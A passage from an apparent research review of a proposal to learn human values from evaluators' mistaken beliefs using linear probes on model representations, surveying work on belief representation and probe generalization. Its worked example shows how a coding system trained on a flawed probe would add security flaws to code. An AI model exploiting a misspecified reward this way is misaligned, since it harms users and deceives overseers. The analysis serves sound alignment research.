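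The adapted model must represent the evaluator's beliefs, errors included. Lang and Forré make three suggestions for achieving this.

One approach is to give the same model only what the evaluator observed. This suits evaluators who are misled because they lack information, such as one reading a log with the error messages removed. It doesn't suit the programmer, who had the whole program and overlooked the flaw. A capable model that read the same program might still represent the flaw. The probe would then have to fit a rating of 3 to a flawed program, and would learn that flaws don't matter, as a naive learner does.

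Another option is to prompt the model to take the evaluator's point of view. For code review, the prompt could describe the reviewer's experience and how long they had to read the code, so it could in principle account for limited skill. But it is hard to show that the prompt changes the model's representation in the right way, because the model may answer as the reviewer would while still internally representing a flaw the reviewer would miss.

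The remaining suggestion is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. This less capable copy might overlook flaws that people overlook. But it might also miss things that are obvious to a person, and its representations may not match those of the finished model. In that case, the representations would have to be translated between the two copies before the probe could be applied to real trajectories.

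### Whether the right concepts are there in linear form

A linear probe works only if the features the person cares about correspond to directions in the representation, so that a weighted sum of the representation's numbers recovers each feature. Researchers often find such directions, but not for every feature.

In a paper presented in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A linear probe on that circle could give high values to the weekend, but not to Tuesday and Friday alone. If those two have equal scores, the days on one side of the line joining them must score higher. The model may also represent the days in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a probe would fail. But a person's values can depend on a concept that a model represents in a form the probe can't use.

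A separate problem is that internal representations often contain thousands of numbers, while the programmer cares about only a handful of features. If the representations of possible programs vary in 500 independent ways and the learner hasn't ruled out any weights, the evaluator's beliefs must produce 500 independent representations. The learner could reduce this number if it could identify the few directions that correspond to things people care about and restrict the probe to them.

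*Sparse autoencoders* seemed a promising tool for this, but results in 2025 were discouraging. These small networks rewrite a representation as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. If those features matched human concepts, somebody could select the relevant ones. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or unreliable labels, and found that the sparse-autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes restricted to sparse-autoencoder features, especially on kinds of data the probes had not been trained on.

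These results are evidence against one way of shortening the list of features, but not against linear probes, which did well in the DeepMind team's test. So the proposal still has to meet the harder version of the spanning condition, in which the evaluator's beliefs must cover the model's dimensions as well as the person's.

### Whether a model represents what somebody else believes

The proposal also requires the model to represent a believed flaw and a real flaw similarly. If the model represents "the reviewer thinks there is a flaw" along one direction and "there is a flaw" along another, a probe trained on the first will not respond to the second, even if it predicts ratings well.

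*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* gives some evidence that models use the same internal slot for a value whether it is real or only believed, and separate the two by how they route information. In one test, Ben paints a cup blue and the model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks. Changing who saw him paint it reversed the answer in about 99% of cases, but had almost no effect when the text directly stated what Anna believed. The test changed the story and observed the answers, so by itself it doesn't show where in the model this happens.

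If facts and beliefs do share a slot, a probe trained on one might well work on the other. But Anna's belief depends only on whether she was watching. To represent a reviewer's belief about a program, a model must also estimate what the reviewer would understand, which is much harder.

Researchers have mostly studied models' answers, and the results are mixed. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) describes research by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person can believe something false. The models had the most difficulty when users stated a false belief as their own. Newer models did much better, at about 95% accuracy, when the belief belonged to a third person. An evaluator whose beliefs a model has to represent is more like the third person, so the failure weakens the proposal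 less than it first appears to. The models in that study are also much less capable than current ones.

The abstract of a talk at Rutgers University (2026) reports that models are sensitive to what characters in written passages believe, but reliably less so than most of the people tested. It also raises the possibility that the same task measures different abilities in people and models. If so, a model could pass by using patterns of wording, without representing a belief in a form that a probe could use.

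Outsiders usually can't train probes on a closed model because they can't see its internal representations. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues point out that much of the published research covers a small number of closed models. They tested 41 open-weight models instead.

How well a model imitates a particular person may depend on the information it has about them. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested whether models could predict individuals' positions, using data from an online debate platform. Demographic information and a person's earlier positions both improved the predictions, and using both usually worked best, although how much each helped varied a lot by topic. A prompt that describes a reviewer might therefore work better if it includes what that reviewer noticed before. However, opinions on debated questions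 are different from beliefs about a piece of code, and the study measured only the models' outputs.

A model may imitate people better if it reasons in writing before it answers. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) compares people and models on four quantities fitted to their behaviour, including memory and choice bias. Written reasoning brought the models' sampling and inference closer to people's. It also improved their performance, which could be a drawback here, since a model that imitates a reviewer should make the reviewer's mistakes.

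*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation counts as a belief: it should usually be right (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). These criteria concern a model's own beliefs. For an imitation of a reviewer, accuracy would have to mean agreement with the reviewer, whether or not the reviewer was right. Uniformity is especially important to Lang and Forré's proposal, because the probe has to apply what it learned from noticed flaws to unnoticed ones.

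Measurements of such representations can be fragile. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes an attempt to replicate earlier work on linear probes for a model's beliefs. The probes again formed a coherent family rather than unrelated classifiers, but interpolating between them gave weaker results than the earlier work reported, even with the original code.

### A proposal without a test

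Nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal. Lang and Forré suggest tests but don't report running any. Dandekar and colleagues derive a limit on the final policy's error, but their theory is about beliefs about an agent's abilities. It doesn't cover whether a probe can carry values over from believed features to real ones.

A test could use programs with known flaws. Reviewers would rate each program before and after learning about its flaws, much as in *Tampered ML*. Researchers would train one probe on the first ratings and the model's representation of the reviewers' beliefs, and another on the same ratings and the model's representation of the actual programs, as a naive learner does. They could then check which probe better predicted the second ratings. Programs with flaws that no reviewer had noticed would matter most, because they require a probe to go beyond its training data.

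### What a probe does outside its training data

The completeness theorem applies to representations as to any other features. If the representation of a real trajectory lies in the span of the representations of the evaluator's beliefs, every probe that fits exact ratings will give the trajectory the same value. Otherwise, the value depends on how the probe was trained.

A common method penalises large weights. The resulting probe's weights have no component at right angles to the span of its training data, so the probe ignores any part of a new representation that lies in those directions. This may not be neutral, because features can overlap. Suppose a representation has two numbers. A valid program produces (1, 0), and a security flaw adds (0.6, 0.8). The programmer never notices flaws, so the representation of their belief is always (1, 0) and the rating is always 3. With a very small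 penalty, the probe's weights will be close to (3, 0).

| Program | Representation of what happened | True value | Probe's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Valid, with a flaw | (1.6, 0.8) | −2 | 4.8 |

The probe assigns the flaw a value of +1.8 only because the flaw shares part of its direction with validity. Nobody rated a program that they believed was flawed. Weights of (3, −8.5) would give the right value for both programs, but they fit the ratings no better than (3, 0). A coding system trained on this probe's scores would add flaws.

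Probes for truth have a similar problem. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported that language models have one direction that separates true from false statements in general, and a second that also separates them but reverses for negated statements. The two directions always agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can't separate them and may fail on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem, much as one confident answer that the evaluator knew to be wrong separated confidence from correctness.

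The learner can at least detect when an input lies outside the span of its training data. In the example, it can split (1.6, 0.8) into (1.6, 0), which the training data cover, and (0, 0.8), which they don't. It could then decline to score the program or ask a person about it. The boundary is less clear in real representations, because small irrelevant variations will probably give the training data a slight component in almost every direction. A probe can then fit a weight for the missing direction, but errors in the ratings may largely determine that weight.
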